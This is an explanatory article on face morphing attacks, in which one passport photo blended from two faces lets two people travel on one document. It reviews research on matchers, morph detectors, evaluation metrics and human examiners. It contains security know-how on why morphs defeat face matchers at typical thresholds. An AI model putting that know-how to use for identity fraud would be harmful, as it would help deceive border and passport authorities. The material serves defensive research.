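# Face morphing attacks and the security of automated identity verification

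## How a morphed photo lets two people share one passport

A face morphing attack is a form of identity fraud in which two people use one identity document. A morph is a single face image blended from photographs of two people, or sometimes more. One of them, the accomplice, applies for a passport and submits the morph as an ordinary portrait. The other, the impostor, later travels on the passport. Both can pass as its holder because the morph resembles each of them.

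Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni introduced the attack to the research literature in 2014, in "The Magic Passport". Much of the concern since then has been about automated border control (ABC) gates, which compare a live photo of the traveller with the photo in the passport's chip. More than 160 states issue passports with such chips, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2025), the UN agency that sets the specifications for travel documents. *Face Re-morphing* (2026), a paper on detecting morphs, describes the usual scenario, in which the accomplice has no criminal record and so obtains a legitimate document. *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, a 2019 survey by Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, gives a version in which the impostor may be a wanted criminal.

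### From the application to the border

Frontex's *Operational and Technical security of Electronic Passports* (2011), a study that the EU's border agency commissioned from PwC, Collis and Radboud University, describes each stage of a passport's life from manufacture to invalidation. The applicant first presents evidence of identity, which for a renewal is usually an earlier document. An officer checks that the evidence is valid and fits the person at the desk, then collects the biometrics. The officer takes fingerprints on the spot, but the portrait can come from either a camera at the desk or a photo the applicant brings. A morph enters the system as a photo the applicant brings. The applicant has far less chance to submit one where the authority controls how the photo is taken, which is known as trusted capture.

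In the United States, an applicant can mail a printed portrait to the passport office, where staff scan it, examine it and issue a passport with that picture on it. Ngan (2024) describes this process in *Updates on Face Morphing*, written at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition software.

An officer who looks at the photo has little reason for suspicion, because the accomplice's name and papers are genuine and the portrait resembles the accomplice. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance for agencies that want to detect morphs, point out that people easily recognise a morph of two faces they know. When both faces are unfamiliar, the morph looks like a photo of another stranger. The Frontex study had already listed an untrustworthy channel for photos as a weakness of the application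 step, and proposed comparing the photo with the applicant at the desk or on delivery of the passport. This check works well against a photo of somebody else but poorly against a morph, since the applicant's own face is part of the image.

Next, an entitlement officer decides whether the applicant may have a passport, and searches sources such as criminal records, tax debts and the applicant's history of lost passports. These searches all concern the accomplice. The officer works from the application file alone and cannot examine the evidence of identity any further.

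The office then personalises a blank passport, writing the holder's details and the face image to the chip as separate groups of data. The face image is mandatory, according to the biometrics researcher Busch (2020) in the lecture *Morph Passports and Border Control*. The office computes a hash value for each group (a short string that changes if anyone alters the data), signs the collection of hash values with a secret key, and closes the chip to further changes. A final quality check compares the chip with the application file, and the two match because both contain the same morph.

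Under Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), a gate checks the passport before it compares the traveller's face with the stored image. It inspects the data page in infrared and ultraviolet light, reads the chip, traces the signature back to the issuing country and recomputes the hash values. ICAO's *Annex 9* (2025), which sets international standards for border formalities, also recommends that gates search Interpol's database of stolen and lost documents, along with other border records. The morphed passport is not in that database because nobody has reported it missing, and a search by name finds the accomplice's record. At a staffed checkpoint, an officer compares the same picture with the same traveller.

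A morph has to pass inspection twice, at the issuing office and at the border. The staff of the issuing office may have only the photo to examine, but at the border it can also be compared with the impostor's live face.

### A genuine document with a false holder

Investigators distinguish forgeries and counterfeits from fraudulently obtained genuine documents, which the proper authority issues based on false information. *Combating identity fraud at Europe's borders*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, makes the same distinction. A passport with a morphed photo is a fraudulently obtained genuine document. The photo is the false information, and everything else on the application may be true.

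Anti-counterfeiting features do not help against morphing. As an ICAO article on its identification programme explains, a passport's security features let an officer recognise a counterfeit or see that somebody has tampered with the document, for instance by swapping the photo. A passport with a morphed photo is neither counterfeit nor altered, because the state itself printed the picture and wrote it to the chip.

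The 2011 Frontex study describes a chip passport as a signed document in which the digital signature ties the data to the issuing country and the biometrics tie the data to the bearer. A morph leaves the signature valid. The signature proves that the state put this image on the chip and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the image shows only one person. The study predicted that better chips would push fraudsters away from forged passports and towards the issuing process or lookalike fraud. Morphing fits that prediction because it needs no forged passport.

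International rules link each passport to its bearer. Under Annex 9, states must issue a separate passport to each person, regardless of age. ICAO endorsed the face in 2002 as the biometric that all countries would use for machine-assisted identity checks, and in 2003 recognised the facial image as the primary identifier for travel documents. Busch quotes ICAO's technical specification, Doc 9303, which describes a machine-verifiable biometric feature "linking the document to its legitimate holder", and summarises the principle as one individual, one passport. EINSTEIN's *The Morphing Attack* (2026), a page from a research project with EU and British funding, uses ICAO's term for this principle, the unique link.

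A morph violates none of this on paper, because the authority has received one application and issued one passport to one named person. The rule fails only when the passport is used and the stored face matches two people. ICAO recommends that passports be valid for five to ten years, so a morph accepted today may still be in use at the border years after the issuing state has changed its photo rules.

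Fingerprints could link the passport to one person again, because the passport office takes them from the accomplice in person and the impostor's would not match. EU member states have had to store two fingerprints in new passports since 2009. But under the 2015 Frontex guidelines, the face is the main biometric at automated border gates and fingerprints are optional.

### Lookalikes, masks and deepfakes

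In lookalike fraud, the traveller uses a genuine passport that belongs to someone with a similar face. The chip holds a bona fide photo, which is an unmanipulated photograph of one person, in this case the rightful holder. The traveller depends on chance resemblance and on an officer or a machine making a mistake. An impostor with a morph needs much less luck, because the stored image already contains the impostor's features.

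Holding a mask up to a camera, or wearing one in front of it, is a presentation attack. It fakes the live image that is compared with the stored photo, which may itself be genuine. Defences against such attacks test whether a real face is in front of the camera, so an impostor with a morphed passport passes them by showing their own uncovered face.

A deepfake video is synthetic or altered footage that gives one person the face of another. It also imitates the live face that is compared with the passport photo, and it mainly threatens remote identity checks over a phone or computer, where the authority does not control the camera. The fraudster may play the video to the camera or use an injection attack, which feeds the video into the software in place of the camera's signal. The fraudster must present a deepfake during the check, whereas a morph is a still image already in the passport,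 where it can deceive checks months or years after it was submitted.

These categories can overlap. Ngan and Grother mention an applicant who holds a printed morph up to the camera during remote enrolment, which is both a presentation attack and a morphing attack. They also mention morphs on fake documents in remote identity checks. Ordinary document inspection becomes useful again there because the document is not genuine.

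### Scores and thresholds

The software that compares the two faces, called a matcher, scores how alike the images are and accepts the pair if the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Border agencies often use the closely related terms false accept rate and false reject rate.

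Suppose a matcher gives scores between 0 and 1, and a tester runs it on 10,000 pairs of photos that each show the same person and 10,000 pairs that each show two different people. The counts below are invented, but they would move in the same direction for any matcher.

| Threshold | Different people accepted | FMR | Same person rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 1% | 50 | 0.5% |
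| 0.50 | 10 | 0.1% | 200 | 2% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.01% | 800 | 8% |

A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more honest travellers. Frontex recommends that face matchers at gates accept no more than 0.1% of impostors and reject no more than 5% of honest travellers. Of the three settings, only 0.50 meets both conditions. At a gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 would send another 600 of them to an officer.

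Testers ordinarily measure the FMR on bona fide photos of different people. A rate of 0.1% therefore gives no protection against a stored image that contains the traveller's own face. Scherhag and colleagues illustrate this with a commercial matcher at its default threshold of 0.5, which corresponded to an FMR of 0.1%. Four comparisons between a morph and photos of its contributors scored 0.75, 0.79, 0.87 and 0.94, all above the threshold. This example covers only one morph and one matcher, so it shows how the attack works but doesn't establish a success rate. A threshold that stopped all four would have to be above 0.94, and raising the threshold causes the system to reject more honest travellers.

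Ngan and Grother advise investigators that a similarity score between those typical of the same person and those typical of different people can point to a morph. They add that ageing, injury, plastic surgery and poor image quality also lower the score. Because passports are valid for ten years, middling scores are common and mostly innocent, which is one reason developers have built separate software to detect morphs.

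### Two kinds of detector

A matcher estimates whether two photos show the same person, while a morph detector estimates whether a photo is a blend of faces. Detectors fall into two classes according to the images they use, and the checkpoint largely determines which class an authority can run.

Single-image morphing attack detection (S-MAD) examines only the suspect photo, looking for traces that common morphing methods leave. It suits the issuing office, where a first-time applicant's portrait may be the only image available.

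Differential detection (D-MAD) compares the suspect photo with a trusted photo of the person presenting it. It is best suited to the border, where a gate or an officer's camera takes a fresh photo. D-MAD software is often based on the same technology as face recognition and uses identity information in both photos. An issuing office can sometimes use D-MAD too. Ngan and Grother suggest comparing a renewal photo with the applicant's earlier passport photos. The comparison photo should not be a morph, though, and an earlier photo that the applicant supplied might be one.

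A detector also produces a score and needs a threshold, and so has two error rates of its own:

- The miss rate (MACER, morphing attack classification error rate) is the share of morphs that the detector passes as bona fide. Older papers call it APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate.
- The false alarm rate (BSCER, bona fide sample classification error rate) is the share of bona fide photos that the detector flags as morphs. Older papers call it BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate.

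If a detector passes 50 of 200 morphs and flags 10 of 1,000 bona fide photos, its miss rate is 25% and its false alarm rate is 1%. Neither rate is very informative alone, because an operator can lower one by moving the detector's threshold, which raises the other.

The older names come from an international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, whose definitions Busch reproduces. Testers following that standard compute the APCER separately for each type of attack, so a low rate for one type doesn't imply a low rate for another. The vocabulary is still mixed, and Ngan reports misses as MACER and false alarms as BPCER on the same slide. The phrase "false positive" can also confuse readers, because for a matcher it means accepting an impostor and for a detector it means flagging an honest person.

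Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which photos are morphs. Laboratory researchers know this because they make the morphs themselves, and they can produce thousands. But mass-produced morphs may share flaws. Scherhag and colleagues warn that a detector trained on them may come to rely on those flaws, and its results would then be a poor guide to how well it detects morphs without them.

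Independent testers therefore use sequestered data, which are images the detector's developers have never seen. NIST has published results on such images since 2019. These tests show much better whether a detector copes with unfamiliar morphs, but the testers still choose which morphs to include, and the ones fraudsters use may differ.

Only field cases show what fraudsters actually submit, but they leave out the morphs that nobody caught. Ngan and Grother write that the prevalence of morphs is unknown and hard to measure without technical means of detection, and that the known cases were found through traditional border security and immigration work. A count of known cases is therefore a minimum.

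## Tests on face recognition systems

### Why one image can match two people

A modern matcher is a neural network that reduces a photo of a face to a list of numbers called an embedding. MobileFaceNet, a small matcher for mobile phones, produces 128 numbers, and many larger matchers produce 512. The matcher treats each embedding as a vector and scales it to a fixed length, so embeddings differ only in direction. Photos of one person should point in nearly the same direction. The similarity score of two photos is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

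In a space with so many dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to 90 degrees apart, and so, usually, are the directions representing the faces of two unrelated people. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021) showed in *Worst-Case Morphs* that the direction hardest for a matcher to distinguish from both contributors to a morph is the one halfway between them. If the contributors are θ degrees apart, this direction is θ/2 from each and has a similarity of cos(θ/2) to both. For two unrelated people, that is about cos(45°), or 0.71.

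Usual thresholds are far lower. *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems* (2020) set the threshold of ArcFace, a matcher common in research, at 0.36 for an FMR of 0.1%. On a cosine scale, this means accepting any two photos less than about 69 degrees apart, so the halfway direction, at 45 degrees, passes easily. If the traveller's live photo were 20 degrees from the photo behind the morph, it would still be at most 65 degrees from the halfway direction and would pass.

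Training a matcher to push different people further apart cannot solve the morphing problem, because the average pairwise cosine among N directions cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), which is about −0.001 for a thousand people. A matcher therefore cannot keep everyone much more than 90 degrees from everyone else. To reliably reject a morph halfway between two people, it has to accept only angles under 45 degrees, which means a cosine threshold above 0.71. Training can help by drawing photos of the same person closer together, so that such a strict threshold rejects fewer honest travellers.

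This argument is about directions, but a passport holds a picture, and an image of a plausible face may not map to the halfway direction. Kelly and colleagues tested how close an image can come, using 506 pairs of people and three matchers set to an FMR below 0.1%. When they used the halfway direction itself, as a list of numbers rather than an image, it matched both people in every pair on every matcher. They then trained a network to produce images close to the halfway direction of one matcher, MobileFaceNet, and that matcher accepted every image for both people.

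The other two matchers, VGG16 and ArcFace, were not used in the training, and they accepted only 34% and 48% of the images. Further optimisation raised those figures to 43% and 61%. Ordinary morphs, made without reference to any matcher, did better against both. Each matcher arranges faces differently, so an image halfway between two people for one matcher need not be halfway for another. This geometry limits how well morphs can work, and only tests on real images show how close they come to that limit.

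### The first experiment and its successors

Matthew Lewis and Philip Statham described morphing as a threat to biometric systems at a conference in 2004. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014) demonstrated the attack on commercial software in *The Magic Passport*. According to *Face morphing*, a University of Twente project page, live images of both people whose faces were combined scored highly against the morphed photos.

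*TetraLoss* (Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues, 2024) lists the experiment as 12 morphs tested on two commercial matchers, VeriLook and Luxand FaceSDK. Twelve morphs are enough to show that the attack can work, but too few to estimate how often it does. Even if a matcher accepted all 12, the true success rate could still be about 74%.

Later studies were much larger. Ibsen and colleagues list twelve vulnerability studies, the largest with 14,305 morphs. Ten of them found at least one commercial matcher vulnerable. Other researchers also tried morphs on a smartphone in a 2017 experiment that was mainly about human viewers.

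Most of these studies report the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that a matcher accepts for both contributors. A morph that matches only the accomplice counts as a failed attack because the impostor can't use it at the border. For example, if a matcher gives a morph 0.80 against the accomplice and 0.45 against the impostor, the attack fails at a threshold of 0.50 because the lower score falls below it.

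### Three families of morph

Researchers sort morphs into three types. Landmark-based methods blend two photos around matching points on the faces. Generative adversarial network (GAN) methods combine the faces inside a neural network trained to produce realistic portraits. Diffusion methods use a newer kind of image generator that forms a picture by removing noise step by step.

Landmark morphs are the oldest and most thoroughly tested family. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, tried several sets of them on three commercial matchers that had been among the top performers in NIST's accuracy tests. They did not name the products, and they used the thresholds that the makers' documentation gave for an FMR of 0.1%.

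| Set of morphs | Number of morphs | Matcher 1 | Matcher 2 | Matcher 3 | Average MMPMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOLAB-1.0, digital | 80 | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| AMSL, digital | 2,175 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 84.8% | 92.7% |
| MorphDB, digital | 100 | 78.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| MorphDB, printed and scanned | 100 | 74.0% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 61.0% |
| SOTAMD, digital | 2,045 | 69.1% | 50.8% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
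| SOTAMD, printed and scanned | 3,703 | 69.9% | 42.1% | 44.6% | 52.2% |

The same three products accept almost all the morphs in one set and reject nearly half in another, partly because the morphs differ in quality. On the digital SOTAMD images, the matchers accepted an average of 77% of the high-quality morphs and 32% of the low-quality ones, so a set's average depends heavily on its mix of high- and low-quality morphs.

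The results also depend on the live photos. BIOLAB-1.0 and AMSL have one comparison photo per contributor, whereas SOTAMD has ten, taken at a simulated border gate in varied lighting, some of them in greyscale. Ferrara and Franco suggest that these conditions may make the matchers harder to fool. The SOTAMD figures are therefore probably a better guide to a real gate, and even there about half of the morphs matched both contributors. Printing and scanning, which many passport applications involve, made little difference on average.

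Early GAN morphs were weaker than landmark morphs. The first GAN method made images only 64 pixels square, well below the passport photo standard. Ferrara and Franco reproduce a later comparison on a single matcher, which accepted every landmark morph and 65% of the morphs from an early high-resolution GAN method. It accepted 94% and 93% of the morphs from two improved GAN methods. After printing and scanning, it still accepted 98% of the landmark morphs and 93% and 81% of the improved GAN morphs.

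The relative success of landmark and GAN morphs also depends on the matcher. When Kelly and colleagues tested both on the same 506 pairs, the two did about equally well against MobileFaceNet, which accepted 97% of landmark morphs and 96% of GAN morphs, and VGG16, which accepted 63% and 65%. ArcFace, however, accepted 85% of the landmark morphs but only 66% of the GAN morphs.

Diffusion morphs have largely caught up with other kinds of morph. *Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks* (2023) compared five kinds made from the same pairs of people, so differences between pairs could not distort the comparison. Diffusion morphs generally came close to the most successful kind on every matcher. The study set its thresholds by the share of bona fide photos rejected (0.1%, 1% and 5%), so its acceptance rates are not directly comparable with figures at an FMR of 0.1%.

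*MorCode* (2024) introduced another generative method and compared it with five existing ones. Of the three matchers tested, MagFace was the most vulnerable, scoring 96.27% on a composite measure of attack success at a false accept rate of 1%. All three were less vulnerable at a stricter threshold, with a false accept rate of 0.1%. Because 1% is ten times the rate Frontex recommends for gates, the 96.27% figure overstates the risk at a border that follows the recommendation.

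### Counting attempts and matchers

A gate usually compares the passport photo with several frames from its camera, and gates from different manufacturers use different matchers and different numbers of frames. Researchers have defined several versions of MMPMR, which differ in how they account for multiple frames and matchers in a single success rate.

Suppose a gate takes five frames of each person, and the matcher matches the morph to all five frames of the accomplice but to only two of the impostor's.

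- MinMax-MMPMR takes the best frame for each person. The morph counts as a full success, since each person got through at least once.
- ProdAvg-MMPMR multiplies the two people's acceptance rates. The morph counts as 1.0 × 0.4, or 0.4 of a success.
- The fully mated morph presentation match rate (FMMPMR) requires every frame of both people to match. The morph counts as a failure.

One matcher and one set of morphs can thus have three success rates. The lenient version suits a gate that lets travellers keep trying, but it inflates the success rate when there are many frames, because one lucky frame per person is enough. FMMPMR suits a system that requires a steady match, but it understates the success rate if the gate needs only one good frame.

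All three versions describe one matcher at a time. In *Morphing Attack Potential*, Ferrara, Franco and colleagues (2022) proposed the Morphing Attack Potential (MAP) table, which varies both the number of attempts and the number of matchers. Each cell gives the share of morphs that match both contributors in at least *r* attempts on at least *c* matchers. With a single matcher, the top cell is the MinMax version of MMPMR and the bottom cell is FMMPMR.

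An invented example shows what the table adds and omits. A tester has 100 morphs, three matchers and three live photos of each contributor. The matchers accept the following numbers of photos, which for simplicity are the same for both contributors.

| Morphs | Matcher A | Matcher B | Matcher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 30 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
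| 10 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 30 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These results give the following MAP table.

| Accepted attempts per contributor | At least 1 matcher | At least 2 matchers | All 3 matchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| All 3 | 30% | 10% | 10% |

Matcher A has a lenient MMPMR of 60% and an FMMPMR of 30%. Both figures are needed because half of the morphs counted in the MMPMR, 30 in all, get past matcher A only two times out of three, and the FMMPMR excludes them. Matcher B's lenient MMPMR is 40%. The MAP table shows that 30% of the morphs fool both matchers, which can't be determined from the two MMPMR figures.

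The MAP table does not show which matcher accepted which morphs. Its top left cell, 70%, is higher than the rate for any single matcher. A border agency that uses matcher C faces a rate of 10% but could not learn this from the table. Ferrara and colleagues warn that the columns do not correspond to particular matchers. In a 2022 presentation of the measure, they suggested a table with one column for assessing a system in actual use.

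The formula also counts matchers separately for the two contributors. A morph can therefore enter the "at least 1 matcher" column when matcher A accepts only the accomplice and matcher B accepts only the impostor, even though neither accepts both. This could be realistic if a passport office and a gate use different software.

None of these measures includes how often the matcher rejects honest travellers. Matcher C in the example might be excellent, or it might reject nearly everyone. The Relative Impostor Attack Presentation Accept Rate (RIAPAR), which Ibsen and colleagues use, adds the share of morph attempts that a matcher accepts to the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. A perfect matcher scores 0, while a matcher that accepts everybody or rejects everybody scores 1.

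The first published MAP results show how weak matchers can distort the measurements. Ferrara and colleagues tested the 5,748 SOTAMD morphs on four publicly available matchers, avoiding commercial products so that they would not expose weaknesses in working border gates. The table below shows three of the ten rows of their results, at thresholds for an FMR of 0.1%.

| Accepted attempts per contributor | At least 1 matcher | At least 2 matchers | At least 3 matchers | All 4 matchers |
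|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| At least 5 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| All 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The table understates the danger of morphs because three of its four matchers were too strict for use at a border gate. They rejected between 27.5% and 31.4% of genuine attempts, and a matcher that strict will also reject many morphs. Only ArcFace, with an FNMR of 6.0%, came near Frontex's limit of 5% false rejections. On the same morphs, Ferrara and Franco's three commercial matchers had average MMPMRs of 55% for the digital images and 52% for the printed ones. Ferrara and colleagues therefore advise testers to use matchers that meet the Frontex requirements and perform about equally well.

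ISO/IEC made MAP an international standard in August 2025 with *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), which covers iris and finger images as well as faces. The standard defines MAP as a measure of how well a class of morphing attacks can deceive one or more biometric systems. Testers can vary the number of attempts and systems to imitate a passport office or a set of gates. According to the introduction, such an evaluation is not a security evaluation. A MAP table gives the success rate of the particular morphs the tester chose.

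### More accurate matchers, little more resistance

Matchers have become far more accurate since 2014, but Ibsen and colleagues describe a "morphing attack paradox", in which matchers that perform better on ordinary photos are more vulnerable to morphs. A matcher improves by learning to recognise someone despite changes in age, lighting or expression, and the same tolerance helps it recognise a contributor in a blended image.

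NIST tests morph detectors as well as matchers. Its continuing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, includes a plot of each matcher's FNMR on ordinary photos (horizontal axis) against its MMPMR (vertical axis). NIST sets every matcher's threshold to an FMR of 0.0001, or 0.01%, ten times stricter than Frontex recommends for gates. An ideal matcher would lie in the bottom left corner because it would rarely reject the right person or accept a morph. A matcher that achieved a low MMPMR by rejecting almost everybody would lie far to the right, so the plot shows the weakness that distorted the 2022 MAP results.

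Circles on the plot mark products that developers submitted to NIST's general accuracy test, and triangles mark products built to resist morphs and submitted to the morphing evaluation. NIST includes the general products for reference and cautions that they were not necessarily designed to handle morphs. They are still the natural comparison for a border agency that already owns an ordinary matcher.

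In May 2026, at a face morphing workshop held by the European Association for Biometrics (EAB), Mei Ngan of NIST presented results for five leading developers: Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, their systems' rates of failing to recognise the right person had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all.

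This is partly because testers set thresholds using comparisons between strangers. If a new version of a matcher gives higher scores to pairs of photos of the same person but leaves strangers' scores unchanged, its FNMR falls while its threshold stays the same. A morph then needs the same score as before to be accepted, and its score may even rise, because the matcher has become better at recognising each contributor in it. Developers could instead use the improvement to set a stricter threshold, but comparing the two versions at a fixed FMR does not take this option into account.

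On the first day of the same workshop, Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna reported early signs from research using MAP that matchers are getting better at resisting morphs, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. She added that the attacks were also evolving and that the problem remained serious.

The two findings may not conflict, since Ngan and Franco measured different things. Ngan followed the products of five companies over time. MAP scores a set of morphs against a panel of matchers, so replacing one matcher with a stricter or less accurate one can lower the table's figures even if no product has improved.

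The morphs may also explain part of the gap. NIST keeps adding new kinds of morph to its detector tests, most recently two based on diffusion, and a matcher might resist an older set but remain vulnerable to newer ones. Different thresholds are another possible explanation, because progress measured at one FMR can be absent at another. Biometric Update reported the direction of both trends but not their size, so these explanations remain open. Ngan's comparison is stronger evidence about products on the market, because it tracks the same developers for seven years and compares their vulnerability with their ordinary error rates.

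### Training matchers to resist morphs

If general progress in face recognition doesn't bring much resistance to morphs, developers can train for it directly. The first published attempt that Ibsen and colleagues describe retrained the last layer of an existing network, using morphs among the training images. Because morphs can carry visible flaws, the network might have learned to reject the flaws instead of the mixture of identities. The researchers therefore gave some genuine pairs similar flaws by applying the morphing process to two photos of the same person.

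*TetraLoss*, the method of Ibsen and colleagues, leaves the original matcher alone and adds a small network that converts each embedding into a new one. Training uses four images at a time: a photo of a person (*a*), a second photo of the same person (*p*), a photo of somebody unrelated (*n*) and a morph to which the first person contributed (*x*). The training procedure tries to reduce this quantity to zero:

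max{ d(*a*, *p*) + *m* − min[ d(*a*, *n*), d(*a*, *x*) ], 0 }

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a fixed margin. The quantity reaches zero only when the second photo of the person is closer than both the stranger and the morph by at least *m*. Since the formula takes the smaller of the two distances, training focuses on whichever of the two is currently closer.

Ibsen and colleagues trained on one collection of photos and tested on another, with morphs from methods they had not used in training. The table shows the results for a large version of ArcFace. The original matcher rejected almost no genuine attempts at any of the three settings, so its RIAPAR comes almost entirely from accepted morphs.

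| FMR | Original RIAPAR | New RIAPAR | Morph attempts accepted by new version | New FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76% | 28% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 58% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.001% | 28% | 16% | 6% | 10% |

At Frontex's recommended FMR, the added network cut accepted morph attempts by almost two thirds and turned away about one honest traveller in a hundred. This is a substantial gain, but more than a quarter of morph attempts still succeeded. At the strictest setting, the gain was smaller and the FNMR was 10%, double Frontex's limit. For a smaller version of ArcFace, the added network made the total worse at that setting, raising RIAPAR from 25% to 32%.

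Tightening the original matcher's threshold from an FMR of 0.1% to 0.001% was enough to reduce its RIAPAR from 76% to 28%, with almost no additional rejections of honest travellers on these photos. Ibsen and colleagues caution that still stricter thresholds would reject too many honest travellers, and they call for tests on more difficult photos and larger numbers of morphs. The training collection was also small, with only 529 people.

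A simpler version of the training left out the unrelated person. The resulting network accepted only 8% of morph attempts at an FMR of 0.1%, much better than 27%. But it rejected 17% of genuine attempts, and 56% at an FMR of 0.001%. It had become better at rejecting morphs but had lost much of its ability to recognise people, which the morph figure alone would not have shown.

Adding a separate morph detector to the original matcher did not help in this experiment. Ibsen and colleagues averaged the two programs' scores, which lowered the scores for morphs but also those for unrelated people, so the threshold for a given FMR moved down and the morphs still passed. The detector helped the retrained matcher at the strictest setting, reducing the large ArcFace's RIAPAR from 16% to 10%. The researchers describe averaging as a baseline, and a system that lets the detector reject a photo on its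 own could behave differently.

Other groups have changed the training itself. *Quadruplet Loss For Improving the Robustness to Face Morphing Attacks* (2024) also trains on sets of four images that include morphs, and describes its results as promising. Developers train most matchers by having the network assign each photo to one of thousands of known people, but a morph has no single right answer because it shows two of them. In *MorphGuard*, Medvedev (2025) splits the classification task into two branches to handle this ambiguity, so that morphs can be included with the ordinary training images, and reports greater resistance on public benchmarks.

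### The twins problem

At the May 2026 workshop, NIST said it hoped that the morphing problem might go away by itself if developers concentrated on "the twins problem". *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* made a similar case in 2020. It argued that making matchers better at telling apart similar people would protect the systems that rely on them, because a good enough matcher would recognise a morph as somebody else.

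Twins and morphs expose the same weakness because both resemble a given person far more than a stranger does. To tell twins apart, a matcher would have to accept a much smaller range of faces as the same person.

If a matcher accepts only angles smaller than *t*, an image can match both contributors only when they are less than 2*t* apart. With *t* at 69 degrees, as for ArcFace in the earlier example, this is true of almost any two people. With *t* at 30 degrees, the contributors would have to be within 60 degrees of each other, and no image could match two unrelated people who are 90 degrees apart. The morphs that remained possible would involve people whom the matcher already rates as similar, and work on twins aims to improve how well matchers separate such people.

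Such a narrow range is hard to keep usable because ageing and poor image quality also widen the angle between two photos of the same person. A matcher that separates twins by fine detail must find that detail in both a small, compressed passport image and a picture taken quickly at a gate.

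## Experiments with human examiners

Officers as well as matchers judge passport photos, at the passport office and often again at the border. Experiments have tested how well people can match a photo to the person presenting it and notice that a photo is a blend, which turn out to be different skills.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

People recognise their friends even in poor photos, but they often cannot tell whether two good photos show the same stranger. Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, summarise the research on this weakness. Viewers find it as hard to compare a live person with a photo as to compare two photos, and they do worse when the two images were taken further apart in time, which is a problem for passport renewals.

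Professional experience does not necessarily make people better at matching faces. Robertson and colleagues cite a 2014 study by White and others in which passport officers matched faces no better than untrained students. A review, *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, found that the federal police officers who check passports at German airports also made errors, and that some were much better than others.

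Morphs exploit this unfamiliarity. In early experiments, psychologists showed viewers a series of images that changed gradually from one face into another. Viewers saw one person up to some point in the series and the other person after it, which suggested that a half-and-half image would pass for only one of the two. But those viewers knew the faces. With strangers' faces, viewers seem to see this sharp switch only if they learn both identities beforehand, and a passport officer has learned neither.

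Forensic facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability with faces, compare strangers' faces more accurately than others do. Examiners learn to distrust their overall impression and compare features one at a time, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026). But many organisations that check identities employ staff without formal training in comparing faces, or do not give staff time for a full comparison.

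### What a warning changed in 2017

Robertson and colleagues asked 28 people at the University of York, with an average age of 20, to act as passport officers at an airport. On each trial, they saw a photo of a "traveller" beside a second photo in a British passport frame. The passport photo could show the traveller, a different person or a morph of the two, in proportions from 90/10 to 10/90. They had to say whether the passport photo showed the traveller, and nobody had told them about morphs.

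Viewers in Robertson and colleagues' experiment accepted 68% of the 50/50 morphs, compared with 91% of the genuine photos and 8% of the photos of somebody else. An impostor would therefore have done far better with a morph than with another person's passport. Robertson and colleagues note that viewers might have seen something odd about some morphs and accepted them anyway because the likeness was good enough.

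In a second experiment, 42 new viewers learned about morphing beforehand, saw an example and read a short tip on the visible flaws that reveal a morph. They could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". They accepted only 21% of the 50/50 morphs as matches, down 47 percentage points from the first experiment but still well above the 8% for a photo of somebody else.

Individual viewers spotted between one and all seven of the 50/50 morphs they saw (14% to 100%). With so few trials, luck must account for part of the spread. A viewer's overall matching score did not reliably predict how many morphs they found, and some people who matched ordinary photos perfectly were very poor at spotting morphs. The only skill linked to catching more morphs was recognising that two ordinary photos showed different people (a correlation of 0.36).

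The third experiment tested the face unlock feature of a Samsung Galaxy S3 phone. The researchers stored a photo on the phone, and each of 20 volunteers tried ten times to unlock it, turning on a swivel chair between attempts to vary the light. The phone unlocked on 91.8% of attempts when the stored photo showed the volunteer, on none when it showed a stranger, and on 27% when it was a 50/50 morph of the two.

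Robertson and colleagues concluded that morphing was far from a reliable way to commit fraud. The phone result is weak support for that conclusion today, because later commercial matchers at ordinary border settings accepted about half or more of the morphs in most sets. The 27% is a share of attempts, so a person who can try several times may do better. A real fraud requires a morph to be accepted for both contributors, but the experiments did not require this of the phone or the viewers.

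### Measuring sensitivity

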